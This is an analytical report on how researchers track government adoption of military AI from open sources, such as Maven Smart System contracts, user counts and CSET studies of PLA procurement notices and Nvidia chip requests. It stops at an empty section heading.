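# Tracking AI adoption in sensitive government systems from open sources

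## What counts as AI adoption, and what can outsiders see?

Governments are putting artificial intelligence into weapons, military headquarters and public utilities, but they say little about where. Buying these systems, funding them and training people to run them leaves records, from which researchers, auditors and journalists piece together what they can. They work largely from open sources, meaning information that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as public records, websites, publications and news.

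"Adoption" is a loose term for what outsiders are trying to track. An army can want a system for years before buying it, then own it for years before anyone's work depends on it. Splitting the process into stages helps, since each stage may leave its own kind of record.

| Stage | What has happened | Public record it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stated interest | An office says it wants the system | Strategy, speech, statement of need |
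| Request | The buyer invites suppliers to make offers | Request for proposals |
| Award | The buyer picks a supplier and signs | Award notice, company press release |
| Trial | A limited group tests the system | Official news story, evaluation report |
| Deployment | Working units receive it | Instructions for access, licence announcements |
| Routine use | Staff work with it day to day | User counts, testimony, training courses |
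| Reliance | The job would suffer badly without it | Orders retiring the old procedure, audits, accounts of outages |

Readers often take a record from the top of this table as proof of something near the bottom. Asking whether each document shows intent, a purchase, deployment or reliance helps avoid this mistake.

### A targeting aid from first trial to daily reports

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is American military software that gathers drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff choose weapons to strike them. Palantir, a US data company, supplies it. MSS grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that when the project began, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone footage.

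Trials came before the big contracts. Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series in which soldiers practise finding, choosing and firing at targets, started in 2020 in the basement of an Army corps headquarters, according to the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). Emelia Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University institute, attended one of the exercises and interviewed people who had built the system. She reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people using MSS had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000. That result comes from an exercise with practice targets, and it doesn't show who would use the software in a war.

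The award followed in May 2024, and three public accounts of it differ. The notice reprinted in AFCEA's *Army Contracts Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* describes a $480 million contract for the "Maven Smart System prototype", with one bid received and an end date in May 2029. Palantir, evidently announcing the same award, called it a "production contract" and put the first order at $153 million. The Department of War's *CDAO Announces New Approach to Scaling Data, Analytics and AI Capabilities* mentioned awards for "mission command applications" and named neither Maven nor Palantir. Someone who read only the AFCEA notice would classify the system as a trial, while someone who read only Palantir's announcement would think it was finished. A keyword search for "Maven" would miss the department's announcement.

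The stages can also happen out of order. In a message to its units, the Marine Corps (2025) covered most of the stages in the table: a statement of urgent need, approval in March 2025, a licence for unlimited access in August, and instructions for opening accounts. When the message went out in September, a field trial with a limited number of users was still running, although the Corps had already bought the system for nearly everyone.

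User counts are an uncertain measure of later adoption. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, estimates roughly 80,000 users. It starts from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and applies Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that there were "over 50 thousand". *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that another senior official, James Mazol, said in September that the figure had been about 50,000 in January and had since passed 100,000. These numbers are consistent if Stanley was giving an out-of-date minimum. They are harder to reconcile with the four-fold rise in users that he also claimed, unless he meant a different period or a single command. None of the three sources reports how many people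 log in on a given day.

The best evidence of reliance on MSS is a reporting requirement. C4ISRNET's *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026) reports that since 7 July 2026 all Marine units have had to file their operational reports through a tool inside MSS, instead of writing and compiling documents by hand. Once a service drops the old procedure, a failure of the new one interrupts its work. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Stanley said that MSS replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, which also suggests reliance, though he evidently had no exact count.

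Combat figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Stanley credited MSS and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on upwards of 13,000 targets in the 2026 war with Iran. This establishes that the systems were used in war, but not how many of those strikes would have happened without them, or how much more slowly. An awkward admission from another official may be better evidence. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which had supplied MSS's language model, Claude, Under Secretary Emil Michael conceded that he could not easily "just turn on a few other models". The remark, quoted by CSIS, shows that the Pentagon depended on that one component, which Michael had little reason to advertise.

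Budget increases came last. The line that pays for MSS licences and related work rose from about $103 million in fiscal 2025 to $240 million in 2026, and the Pentagon has asked for more than $2 billion for 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that MSS become a "program of record", a formal programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. Several commands were already using it in live conflicts, so a researcher who dated adoption from that status would be years late.

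### Three kinds of sensitive system

A government system is sensitive if its failure, misuse or exposure could kill many people or weaken the state's defences. Three kinds of system matter most for open-source work, and each leaves different evidence.

A command system is the people, software and communications through which a military makes decisions and passes orders. MSS is one example. Command software needs thousands of users, who have to be told about it. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the systems that warn of attack, support decisions on nuclear weapons and carry the orders. It has far fewer users and much tighter secrecy, so outsiders rely on what officials choose to say. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger a society, such as power, water, transport and communications. Private companies and local authorities run much of it,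 so the evidence is spread among many owners and regulators.

Much of the AI in all three takes the form of decision-support systems, which sort information or propose options for a human who decides. The label sounds modest, and people disagree about where it stops applying. Probasco called MSS "an AI-based decision-support system", but the Marine Corps bought it as a platform for "battle management command and control". MSS appears in a later Marine list, summarised in Semper Admin's *Enterprise AI, Data, and Software Platforms*, as a data-integration and decision-support system.

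A former senior defence official distinguished software that suggests targets for people to review from software the military uses to do the targeting itself, in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026; CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link its sensors, commanders and weapons in one network). According to CSIS's description of the public demonstrations, a user can pick a target, compare weapons and order the strike without leaving MSS. This describes what the software allows, but no contract or budget line records how carefully people check its suggestions at each step.

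### Why states publish, and why they hold back

Most of the useful records exist because a government needed something from people outside the room.

A government that needs suppliers can publish a request for proposals, a public invitation to bid that has to describe the product well enough for an unfamiliar company to offer it. CSET found such requests from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) strikingly explicit, probably because the PLA hopes to reach commercial firms outside the traditional arms industry. After the government chooses a supplier, an award notice may name the winner and the price. Outsiders can lose sight of the request stage altogether, even when no one imposes secrecy. Stanley, for example, has urged vendors to use a Pentagon marketplace where a five-minute pitch video meets the competition rules and only government customers with an account can browse the offers.

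Adopting AI takes money, which in many countries only a legislature can grant. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* is one of many public documents that present and justify the President's budget request. These documents show plans and prices, but Congress may not approve the plans. Legislatures also require testimony and reports, including the AI use case inventories, which are lists of AI applications that US civilian agencies must publish each year.

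Adopting AI also requires staff, and job advertisements name the skills needed and sometimes the software or the unit. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in 2025 that it required data scientists with AI expertise. Such a statement is both a request for funding and a sign of a recruiting need. Large organisations also have to instruct their existing staff, which is why the Marine Corps put its account-opening steps on a public website. In a patent, an inventor discloses a method in return for legal protection, and the disclosure shows what someone has worked out, whether or not it has a buyer.

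A state that wants to deter rivals also has a reason to boast about its speed. Officials' speeches and filmed demonstrations serve that purpose, and they also benefit the supplier. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes a second former official who dismissed Stanley's public demonstration of MSS as an "extended Palantir commercial".

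Governments have equally ordinary reasons to withhold information. Details of a working system could help an enemy evade or sabotage it. Independent researchers sometimes accept this. Probasco, for example, left out operational specifics of MSS, judging them inappropriate to publish. Governments also withhold information to protect a negotiating position or avoid embarrassment. When reporters asked whether the change of programme status might disrupt commands during operations, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security. One of the former officials objected that a department so worried about security would not post daily videos of its strikes.

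That complaint points to a bias in all the evidence. Governments disclose successes and needs more readily than failures, costs and dependence. In October 2026 the Marine Corps publicly widened access to MSS, specifying which units would get accounts and who should oversee them. While reporting *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, Vincent (2026) asked the Pentagon, the Corps and Palantir what the associated contract was worth, but their spokespeople did not immediately answer.

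### Who does the looking

Research institutes do much of the systematic tracking, usually with policy in mind. According to CSET, the aim of monitoring the PLA's requests is to track capabilities, spot shifts in priorities and catch early signs of operational deployment. In an earlier study of Chinese contracts, CSET also looked for gaps in export controls. Auditors, who have access that others lack, examine whether the spending achieved anything. In April 2025 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding CJADC2 or tracking its progress. Intelligence services read the same public material alongside their secret sources, but seldom publish the result.

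Journalists supply much of what the official record leaves out. The March 2026 memo on MSS reached the public through Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) and DefenseScoop's coverage. Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven draws on more than 200 interviews.

Open sources can rest on material that is not public. CSIS relied partly on unpublished Palantir documents, and Probasco on interviews with people she did not name. Anyone can read their published findings, but readers cannot check the original material. The public knows as much as it does about MSS partly because insiders talked, and there is no reason to expect insiders to talk about a Chinese or Russian system.

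### What counts as AI

Every count of AI systems depends on a definition, and the definitions in use differ a good deal.

Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples, counts as AI under any definition. The computer-vision models that mark vehicles in MSS video feeds therefore qualify, as do the large language models that summarise documents and answer typed questions. But MSS also includes a map, a store of data and a chain of digital approval forms, much of which would be considered ordinary software anywhere else. Of the $2 billion requested for 2027, more than $1.5 billion would widen access to all of MSS, so nobody can tell from that figure how much the Pentagon spends on AI.

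Older automation is harder to classify. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) counts as AI both the rule-based programs that recognise a missile launch and estimate its path, and expert systems, which apply rules written down from specialists' knowledge. By that definition, AI has been part of nuclear systems for decades. Mishra and Reiner also note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly, whereas in 2025 Strategic Command spoke of using it to speed up human decisions. Someone tracking only the term "AI" would conclude that it entered nuclear systems between those dates. The new wording surely reflects some real change, but it may also reflect older automation being relabelled as AI.

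With language models, the difficulty is deciding what counts as one system. Stanley reported that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for commercial models, had 1.2 million users and over 60,000 deployed AI "agents", some of which answer questions about the law. A tracker could count the whole portal as one adoption or count each agent separately.

The total in a US federal AI inventory can change because the reporting rules change, even if agencies' use of AI does not. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets those rules. Its *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) defined AI broadly enough to include systems with no autonomy, and required agencies to list planned uses and keep retired ones on the list, marked as such. A raw total therefore combined planned, working and retired systems. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025),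 which governs purchases, leaves out common commercial products with AI inside, such as a word processor. For the 2025 lists, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) let civilian agencies report off-the-shelf AI in consolidated form because itemising it had become impracticable, so an agency could use more AI than the year before but list fewer entries.

Totals can also rise sharply. FedScoop reported that NASA's entries rose by 330 per cent in a year to 340, which implies about 79 the year before. Some of the increase may be new AI and some may be better record-keeping, but the total doesn't show how much came from each.

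The best-known figure for China needs the same care. CSET identified 343 AI-related equipment contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, or about 0.5 per cent. Its headline share is 1.9 per cent, but this covers public contracts related to "AI or autonomy", which is a wider category, and may be calculated from a different set of contracts.

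## What do Chinese military procurement notices show?

The PLA publishes notices for much of what it wants to buy and often announces who won the contract. CSET has based three studies on these notices: one on contracts awarded in 2020, one on contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024, and one on what the PLA asked for in those two years. Together they give good evidence that Chinese units want AI and are paying for some of it, but very little evidence about whether anyone uses the AI that is delivered.

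### The 343 contracts of 2020

In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) started with 66,207 records that PLA units and state-owned arms companies issued between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public notices of a contract award. The researchers searched those notices for 14 terms, including "algorithm", "unmanned" and "learning", and got 523 hits. They read the hits and discarded 180, because "learning" also matched notices about military education and "automatic" matched notices about machine tools. The remaining 343 contracts make up CSET's 1.9 per cent of public awards. This is a fairer measure than their share of all the records, since most of those are not awards.

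The researchers used some judgement in deciding which contracts to include. They counted off-the-shelf drones but not drone wing parts, and they included research on algorithms that use seismic waves to work out how deep a projectile has gone, which could be ordinary geophysics. They then sorted the contracts by purpose and had Elicit, an AI research assistant, repeat the sorting as a check. Elicit's labels matched theirs in 50 per cent of cases, and in 62 per cent after one of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and changed some labels. The breakdown is therefore rough. It puts 121 contracts under intelligent or autonomous vehicles, 63 under intelligence and surveillance, and 38 under maintenance and logistics.

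Only 15 contracts concerned command and control, and 14 concerned automatic target recognition. One of the clearer ones went to 4Paradigm, a large Chinese AI company, for a model to help battalion and company commanders make decisions. Most of the others had names as vague as "intelligent control equipment". Fedasiuk and colleagues thought it likely that the PLA's most important command projects were classified, so they also used company advertisements. DataExa, for example, offers software that maps information about US aircraft carriers and their escorts, and lists a branch of the PLA among its clients. The researchers could not confirm from the records that the PLA had bought every system they described.

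The collection gives some idea of how much the PLA keeps secret. It included the titles of confidential and secret notices, though not their details, so readers can work out how often the PLA classified each type of notice.

| Type of notice | Number in 2020 sample | Confidential or secret | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement (a unit sets out a need) | 5,620 | 2,915 | 52% |
| Bid solicitation | 10,691 | 3,183 | 30% |
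| Inquiry | 12,931 | 663 | 5% |
| Contract award | 21,086 | 2,513 | 12% |

The PLA classified more than half of its requirements, so the published ones probably lean towards less sensitive needs. It classified a smaller share of its contract awards, but this isn't very reassuring because it may not announce its most secret contracts at all.

Official procurement records treat state-owned arms companies as extensions of the military. The biggest buyer among the 343 contracts was one of these companies, the missile and space group CASC, which awarded 82. The PLA's five service branches together awarded 188. A "PLA AI contract" can therefore be a rocket manufacturer's purchase of a testing tool, which is weak evidence of what soldiers have. According to CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, only 232 of the notices identified the end user, and the PLA had blanked out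 parts of some of them.

The spending figures are weaker than the counts. Only 205 notices listed a price, and those prices total about $49 million, an average of $240,000 per contract. CSET estimates that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That figure appears to come from multiplying the 1.9 per cent share by an equipment budget of roughly $86 billion, which assumes that AI accounts for the same share of spending as it does of public contracts. The priced AI contracts were small, which suggests a lower share, but large classified projects could push the true total well above the estimate. CSET describes $1.6 billion as a minimum and compares it with American spending, but these records only establish a minimum of $49 million.

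### How CSET counted in 2025

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related award notices dated from January 2023 to December 2024. Across these notices, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The 2,090 notices with prices totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each.

The researchers had far too many documents to read, so they used a mixture of word lists, a language model and human review:

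1. They searched for notices containing any of several hundred Chinese terms connected with AI. Some were specific, such as "convolutional neural network". Others were loose, such as "algorithm", "unmanned" and "Internet of Things".
2. They checked the project title of each notice against two further lists. Words on one list marked it as AI-related, and words on the other marked it as unrelated.
3. They gave each notice to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, with a definition of "AI-related" and asked it to judge.
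4. If the title check and the model agreed, they accepted the answer. If the two disagreed, a person read the notice and decided.

The title list is broad. It includes "data", "server", "analysis", "software", "computing" and "experiment", any of which could appear in the title of a notice for a payroll system. The definition given to the model was also broad, covering any notice that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, hardware that may enable them, or the collection and processing of data.

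The human check can catch a mistake only if the title list and the model don't both make it. Suppose a naval institute buys a server to store weather readings, and the notice passes the first search because it mentions an algorithm. "Server" in the title marks it as AI-related, and the model can reasonably classify it the same way, since the definition covers data processing. The notice then enters the count without anyone reading it. McFaul and colleagues checked a subset by hand and described the model's work as accurate, but they gave no error rate. In any kind of record, such mistakes can quickly outnumber the true cases when the thing being counted is rare.

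The method can also exclude the notices most useful for studying adoption. The list of title words that count against a notice includes "maintenance", "equipment" and "communication", and combinations such as "drone" with "battery" or "spare parts". Those exclusions make sense for a study of who supplies AI. But a unit that orders drone batteries or pays to maintain an intelligent system probably already owns and uses one, so the filter tends to remove evidence of use while keeping evidence of purchase. A title can also contain words from both lists, and it is unclear from the published method which list takes precedence.

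The study's findings are more solid on suppliers, its main subject. After crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned, and they won 764 contracts. State-owned companies won fewer but larger contracts, averaging about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for the other companies. This classification depends on how companies describe themselves. The top winner among those not calling themselves state-owned was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, including one for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System". The speech-recognition company iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in the firm in 2021, but iFlytek executives ended up among the firm's owners.

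### Did the purchases grow?

McFaul and colleagues reported that AI-related notices rose 16 per cent, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The increase is actually 20 per cent. They may have divided the 210 extra notices by the 2024 total, which gives 16.8 per cent, instead of the 2023 total. They also called May to December a seven-month period, when it is eight. They correctly reported that the value of the notices rose 12.5 per cent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

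These slips don't change the direction of the trend, but a gap in the data is more serious. Some contracts from January to April 2023 are missing, so the comparison starts in May. The researchers acknowledged that they could not draw definitive conclusions, but shortly afterwards they wrote that the PLA had "significantly expanded" its AI procurement between January 2023 and December 2024. A monthly chart with records missing at the start will slope upwards even if procurement hasn't changed. That leaves a single comparison between two eight-month periods, and part of the rise between them could come from the PLA posting more of its purchases publicly.

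PLA purchases of AI very likely grew between 2020 and 2024, but we can't work out by how much from comparing the 2021 and 2025 studies. The 2021 study found about 43 AI contracts a month, and the 2025 study found about 143 a month over the two periods with usable records. But in the earlier study, Fedasiuk and colleagues searched for 14 terms and removed false hits by hand, whereas McFaul and colleagues later used hundreds of terms and a looser definition.

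Counts of AI procurement depend heavily on the keywords used. The data vendor Datenna holds more than 850,000 PLA procurement records going back to 2020. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) reports that two Chinese keywords, translated as "smart" and "intelligence", matched 1,617 tenders. That is well below CSET's count of 2,857, even though Datenna's collection covers a longer period and CSET counted only awards.

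### What the PLA asked for

Award notices tend to be terse. For instance, Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". Requests usually contain more detail. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used the 2025 method to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, then read a large subset on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting. The requests included formal tenders, requests for quotations, and disclosures of procurement intent, in which the PLA announced only that it planned to buy something.

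Several of the PLA's requests for decision-support systems concerned events outside combat. It wanted software that would gather news, social media and business data, display major events at home and abroad, and predict unrest or political tension. In one notice, it asked for "trend prediction for certain types of events", and in at least one other, it sought help for commanders planning a response to such events. For uses closer to combat, the PLA asked for a system that would match intelligence from several sources by target location, and for one that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues connect the PLA's interest in decision-support systems to its doubts about its own officers' judgement.

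The American military divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and the timing, striking, and assessing the damage. Most of the Chinese requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking. The PLA wanted to recognise submarines from sonar data, improve the homing of torpedoes, and help missiles tell targets from background clutter. A few requests covered damage assessment, such as measuring structural damage in panoramic drone images. The notices are therefore much better evidence of interest in AI that locates targets than in AI that chooses when to attack them, although the PLA would have good reason to classify requests for the second kind.

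The requests for sensing technology were heavily maritime. The PLA asked for predictions of tides, currents and fog, models of normal ship traffic, and measurements of underwater noise, salinity and temperature. An ocean scientist might want the same things, but a navy needs them because temperature and salinity affect sonar, and because it has to know what normal ship traffic looks like to spot unusual movements. Probasco and colleagues conceded that they could seldom tell research, safety and military purposes apart, so they assumed a military purpose because the PLA was the buyer. That assumption seems fair given the buyer, but it doesn't establish the purpose of any particular tide model.

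It was also hard to tell whether some requests involved AI at all. The space requests were short, and "algorithm" in them could have meant ordinary orbital mechanics. Few of the cyber requests for running and securing networks explicitly mentioned AI techniques. The researchers generally included doubtful cases. The purpose of a request could also be unclear. The Chinese word *mubiao* (目标), which the researchers translated as "target", can also mean any object that a sensor detects, so a request for "space target detection" might be for attacking satellites or just tracking them. The researchers chose not to count requests by technique or task because many notices were too vague or covered several at once. Their findings are best read as a list of things that at least one PLA office wanted, with a general sense of where requests clustered.

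Readers have little chance to check the 2026 study's interpretation. CSET withheld references to individual requests because they were sensitive and because the documents had disappeared from the web. It had released all 343 award notices for the 2021 study.

### Small budgets and short deadlines

Most of the requests had fairly small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues took this as a sign of trials and prototypes, and found no requests for major weapons systems. Their reasoning is sound for products that still need to be developed. A working command system has to connect to existing radios, databases and weapons, pass security tests, and come with training for its operators. A supplier with six months and a small budget might demonstrate such a system but could hardly finish it. Funding many small projects also makes sense for a buyer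 that expects most of them to fail.

A short deadline suggests a trial when the notice is for a new algorithm, but it can suggest deployment when the product already exists. One of the requests for base security was for more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses. A supplier could deliver those quickly because other customers already buy similar products, and a purchase of that size looks more like equipping a site than running an experiment. If the PLA classifies its large programmes, the public notices will also consist mostly of small projects, however much it spends on the large ones.

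Probasco and colleagues acknowledged that they had no classified records, no information on how well any of the systems performed, and no way of knowing whether a request had led to something workable that the PLA adopted. They wrote that measuring adoption was "beyond the scope of this paper". The study covers the stated interest and request stages of adoption, with hints about trials.

The two recent studies cover the same two years, but dividing the 2,857 awards in one by the 9,000 requests in the other doesn't give the share of requests that ended in a contract. One project can produce a statement of intent, a tender and a request for quotations before it produces an award, and several months of awards are missing. The 2020 records also include 2,845 notices that modified or annulled an earlier one. It would be better to follow individual projects from request to award. Some of the 2020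 award notices carry a project number that might allow this, though many don't.

### Asking for Nvidia chips

The difference between seeking and receiving is clearest for computer chips, because the United States has been trying since 2022 to keep the most advanced ones from the PLA. Two groups of researchers examined the notices in 2026, and both sometimes overstated what the notices show.

In April, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reported hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen export-controlled Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling. In July 2024, a unit sought to rent ten million core-hours of supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips, which would give it the computing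 power without importing anything. These cases are all requests, although the paper lists them under the heading "The PLA is acquiring advanced U.S. chips". McFaul and Bresnick acknowledged that the documents could not show the scale on which the PLA uses such chips. Many of the notices they read required Chinese technology instead.

The claim that the PLA is deploying Chinese language models also rests on requests. But a unit can get these models much more easily, because DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, releases models openly and they don't have to be smuggled. In August 2025 a unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, summarise, draft documents and analyse flight paths. Such models do most of these tasks well, and it would be surprising if nobody in the PLA now used them that way. Another notice was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles,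 and a request alone is much weaker evidence that such a system works.

In June, the business-intelligence company WireScreen published its own study, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), which drew on more than 3,800 procurement records and concluded that the PLA "continued acquiring" restricted chips. The company's announcement, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (WireScreen, 2026), was equally firm. Savannah Billman was more careful in her article on the study for The Wire China, *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026). She reported that PLA units and academies had sought particular models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and that nearly half of these requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. But she added that the records did not show whether controlled items had reached the military.

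Repeated requests can even be a sign that purchases failed. A unit that advertises for A100s three times may have received three batches, or none and kept trying. The 540 mentions therefore show persistent demand, but they can't be converted into a number of chips.

Award notices show who won a contract, but not whether the goods were delivered. In 2022 Sitonholy, a Chinese company that was then one of Nvidia's "elite" partners, won a contract worth about $117,000 to supply accelerators to a PLA cyber unit. As The Wire China noted, the records don't show whether it fulfilled the contract. Two years later the US Department of Commerce sanctioned the company for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation. The sanction makes delivery more likely, because a government with other sources of information also concluded that Sitonholy was supplying the PLA, but it doesn't confirm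 this order. Nvidia says it has had no business with Sitonholy for several years. It also dismissed the idea that the PLA "relies on" a few dozen second-hand chips, arguing that China has more than enough of its own. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that argument, but it is right that the PLA could want a chip without depending on it.

Searches of the notices can also undercount chips. Costello found that American accelerators were frequently disguised in the records inside supposedly domestic servers. A signals-intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a building contract worth about $354,000 whose deliverables included four Nvidia workstations. A title search could easily miss this contract, especially if it treats "construction" as a sign that a notice is unrelated to AI, as CSET's 2025 title list does.

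The strongest recent case concerns a completed purchase. *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reports that a university with deep ties to the PLA bought the chips in October 2026. Washington had opened a route for licensed H200 sales to China the previous December, but this university was on the US export blacklist. A recorded purchase is much better evidence than a request, but linking this purchase to a weapon would require further evidence of what the university's researchers ran on the chips and for whom. A week later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, more cautiously described China's military as "seeking" Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

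## What do American contract records show and miss?

The United States publishes much more about its military purchases than China does. Anyone can look up the supplier, price and buying office for many unclassified contracts. Finding out whether a product contains AI is harder, because few fields in a contract record describe what the product does.

### Where the records are

Two government websites hold most of the public contract records. SAM.gov carries agencies' notices about purchases, including solicitations (such as requests for proposals), award notices, and justifications for not holding a full competition. USAspending lists awards, the money committed, and later changes. Neither site carries classified contracts. The Pentagon also announces its larger contracts in a daily bulletin, and commercial sites copy all of this into searchable profiles.

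For each USAspending entry, a contracting officer chooses the closest product and industry codes from fixed lists. The description is free text and can be a full paragraph or just a product's name. Subcontract reports come from the main contractor, which names firms it pays to do part of the work. A company that sells to the government through someone else is most likely to appear in these reports, if it appears at all.

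### Searching for one system

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is a good test of contract records because so much about it is public from other sources. AFCEA, Palantir and the Pentagon announced its May 2024 contract in three different ways. HigherGov, a commercial site, reproduces the contract record as it stood in September 2025.

| Field | Entry for the Maven contract | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
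| Description | "Production follow-on" contract for MSS, plus a prototype user interface | The product's name and rough stage |
| Funding office | Chief Digital & AI Officer | The only mention of AI in the record |
| Product code | AC35 | Defence research and development |
| Industry code | 541715 | Scientific and engineering research |
| Competition | Not competed, one bid | Palantir had no rival |
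| Ceiling | $1.275 billion, up from $480 million | The most that the Pentagon may order |
| Place of performance | Palo Alto, California | Where Palantir works, not where soldiers use MSS |
| Subcontracting plan | None, "No Subcontracting Possibilities" | No sign of any other company's technology |

According to the description, the contract covers both production of MSS and a prototype of a new interface. AFCEA's notice and Palantir's announcement disagreed over whether the Pentagon had bought a prototype or a finished product, so each described only part of the purchase. The description also identifies the contract as a follow-on to an "other transaction agreement", which the Pentagon often uses for prototypes and which falls outside the ordinary procurement rules. The trial stage therefore ran under an earlier agreement, which a search for this contract would not return.

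The dollar figures need careful reading, because the ceiling is about four times what the Pentagon had committed. HigherGov gives two figures for the amount committed, $292.7 million and $328.9 million, and only the smaller one fits its statement that the Pentagon had used 23 per cent of the ceiling. USAspending is a better source for the exact sum than a copy such as HigherGov.

The codes on contract notices are of limited help in finding these systems. One Palantir data platform was in production but coded as research, a category that also includes all kinds of laboratory work. A buyer in Quantico, Virginia, ordered licences for Gotham, another Palantir data platform, under a code for business software sold as a service. A third notice, *Data-as-a-Service Platform* (2024), has both code fields blank, so no search by code would find it.

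Searching for "Maven" finds more contracts. HigherGov's *Tradewinds Maven Smart System (MSS)* (2024) copies an award notice for a second contract, signed four months after the first. Defense Daily reprints the Pentagon's announcement of a $99.8 million award under this contract. The award is for user licences for the "Maven Smart System AI tool". Searching announcements for "AI" would therefore find the second contract but miss the first, although both are for the same software.

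Other Maven purchases fall under a broad agreement between Palantir and the Army. HigherGov lists one order whose entire description is "Maven Smart System (MSS)". Another, on the contract-tracking site Govly, pays for Palantir staff to support MSS for Fifth Corps at Fort Knox. This is unusually good evidence of deployment, because on-site support suggests that the headquarters already has the software. But HigherGov also lists trial licences for a defence agency's financial operations under the same agreement, so a total of all its orders would include financial software as well as battlefield software.

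A repeat purchase can be better evidence of use than a first purchase, because an office that pays again has probably been using the software. The Quantico buyer's *Limited Source Justification* (2023) covers Gotham licences, and its *Limited Source Justification* (2024) covers "Cloud Sustainment Licenses" for the same product. The two orders fall under different parent contracts, so a search for one parent contract number would miss the other order. Both order numbers begin with HS0021, which identifies the buying office.

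### Comparing American and Chinese contracts

These problems affect any count of AI contracts. CSET compared the contracts that the Pentagon and the PLA published between April and November 2020 for seven uses of AI, including autonomous vehicles, intelligence, logistics, and command and control. It found 300 American contracts and 119 Chinese ones, and concluded that the two militaries were giving comparable attention to a similar set of uses, especially vehicles and intelligence.

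The totals don't show that the United States bought two and a half times as much military AI as China. CSET's earlier study found 343 Chinese contracts in almost the same months, so the comparison evidently used a narrower selection. CSET also cautioned that the two countries have very different bureaucracies, arms industries and procurement systems, that the pandemic was disrupting purchases, and that many contracts did not fit clearly into any of the seven categories.

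The 300 American contracts went to 249 suppliers, of which 213 won just one and only eight won three or more. In China, 102 suppliers shared the 119 contracts. Universities won 14 per cent of the Chinese contracts but only 3 per cent of the American ones. CSET inferred that military AI has a wider range of suppliers, and smaller ones, than the rest of the arms industry. That is probably right, but counting contracts is likely to exaggerate the difference. A small firm with one AI product tends to get a contract that describes that product, whereas a large arms company can build AI into an aircraft without any separate record of it.

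CSET found that neither military had spent much on AI for command and control, but warned that its data and research approach might explain the result. The warning deserves more weight than the finding. Soldiers began testing Maven software at an Army corps headquarters that same year, 2020. Command software is also easy to miss in contract data. The 2024 Maven contract is for one of the best-known command systems in the world, but a keyword search of its description would not identify it as AI. A researcher who found it might reasonably classify it as intelligence, since Maven began as a tool for analysing drone footage. When Probasco and colleagues later read Chinese requests instead of awards, they found plenty of interest in software for commanders.

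### How AI gets in without a record

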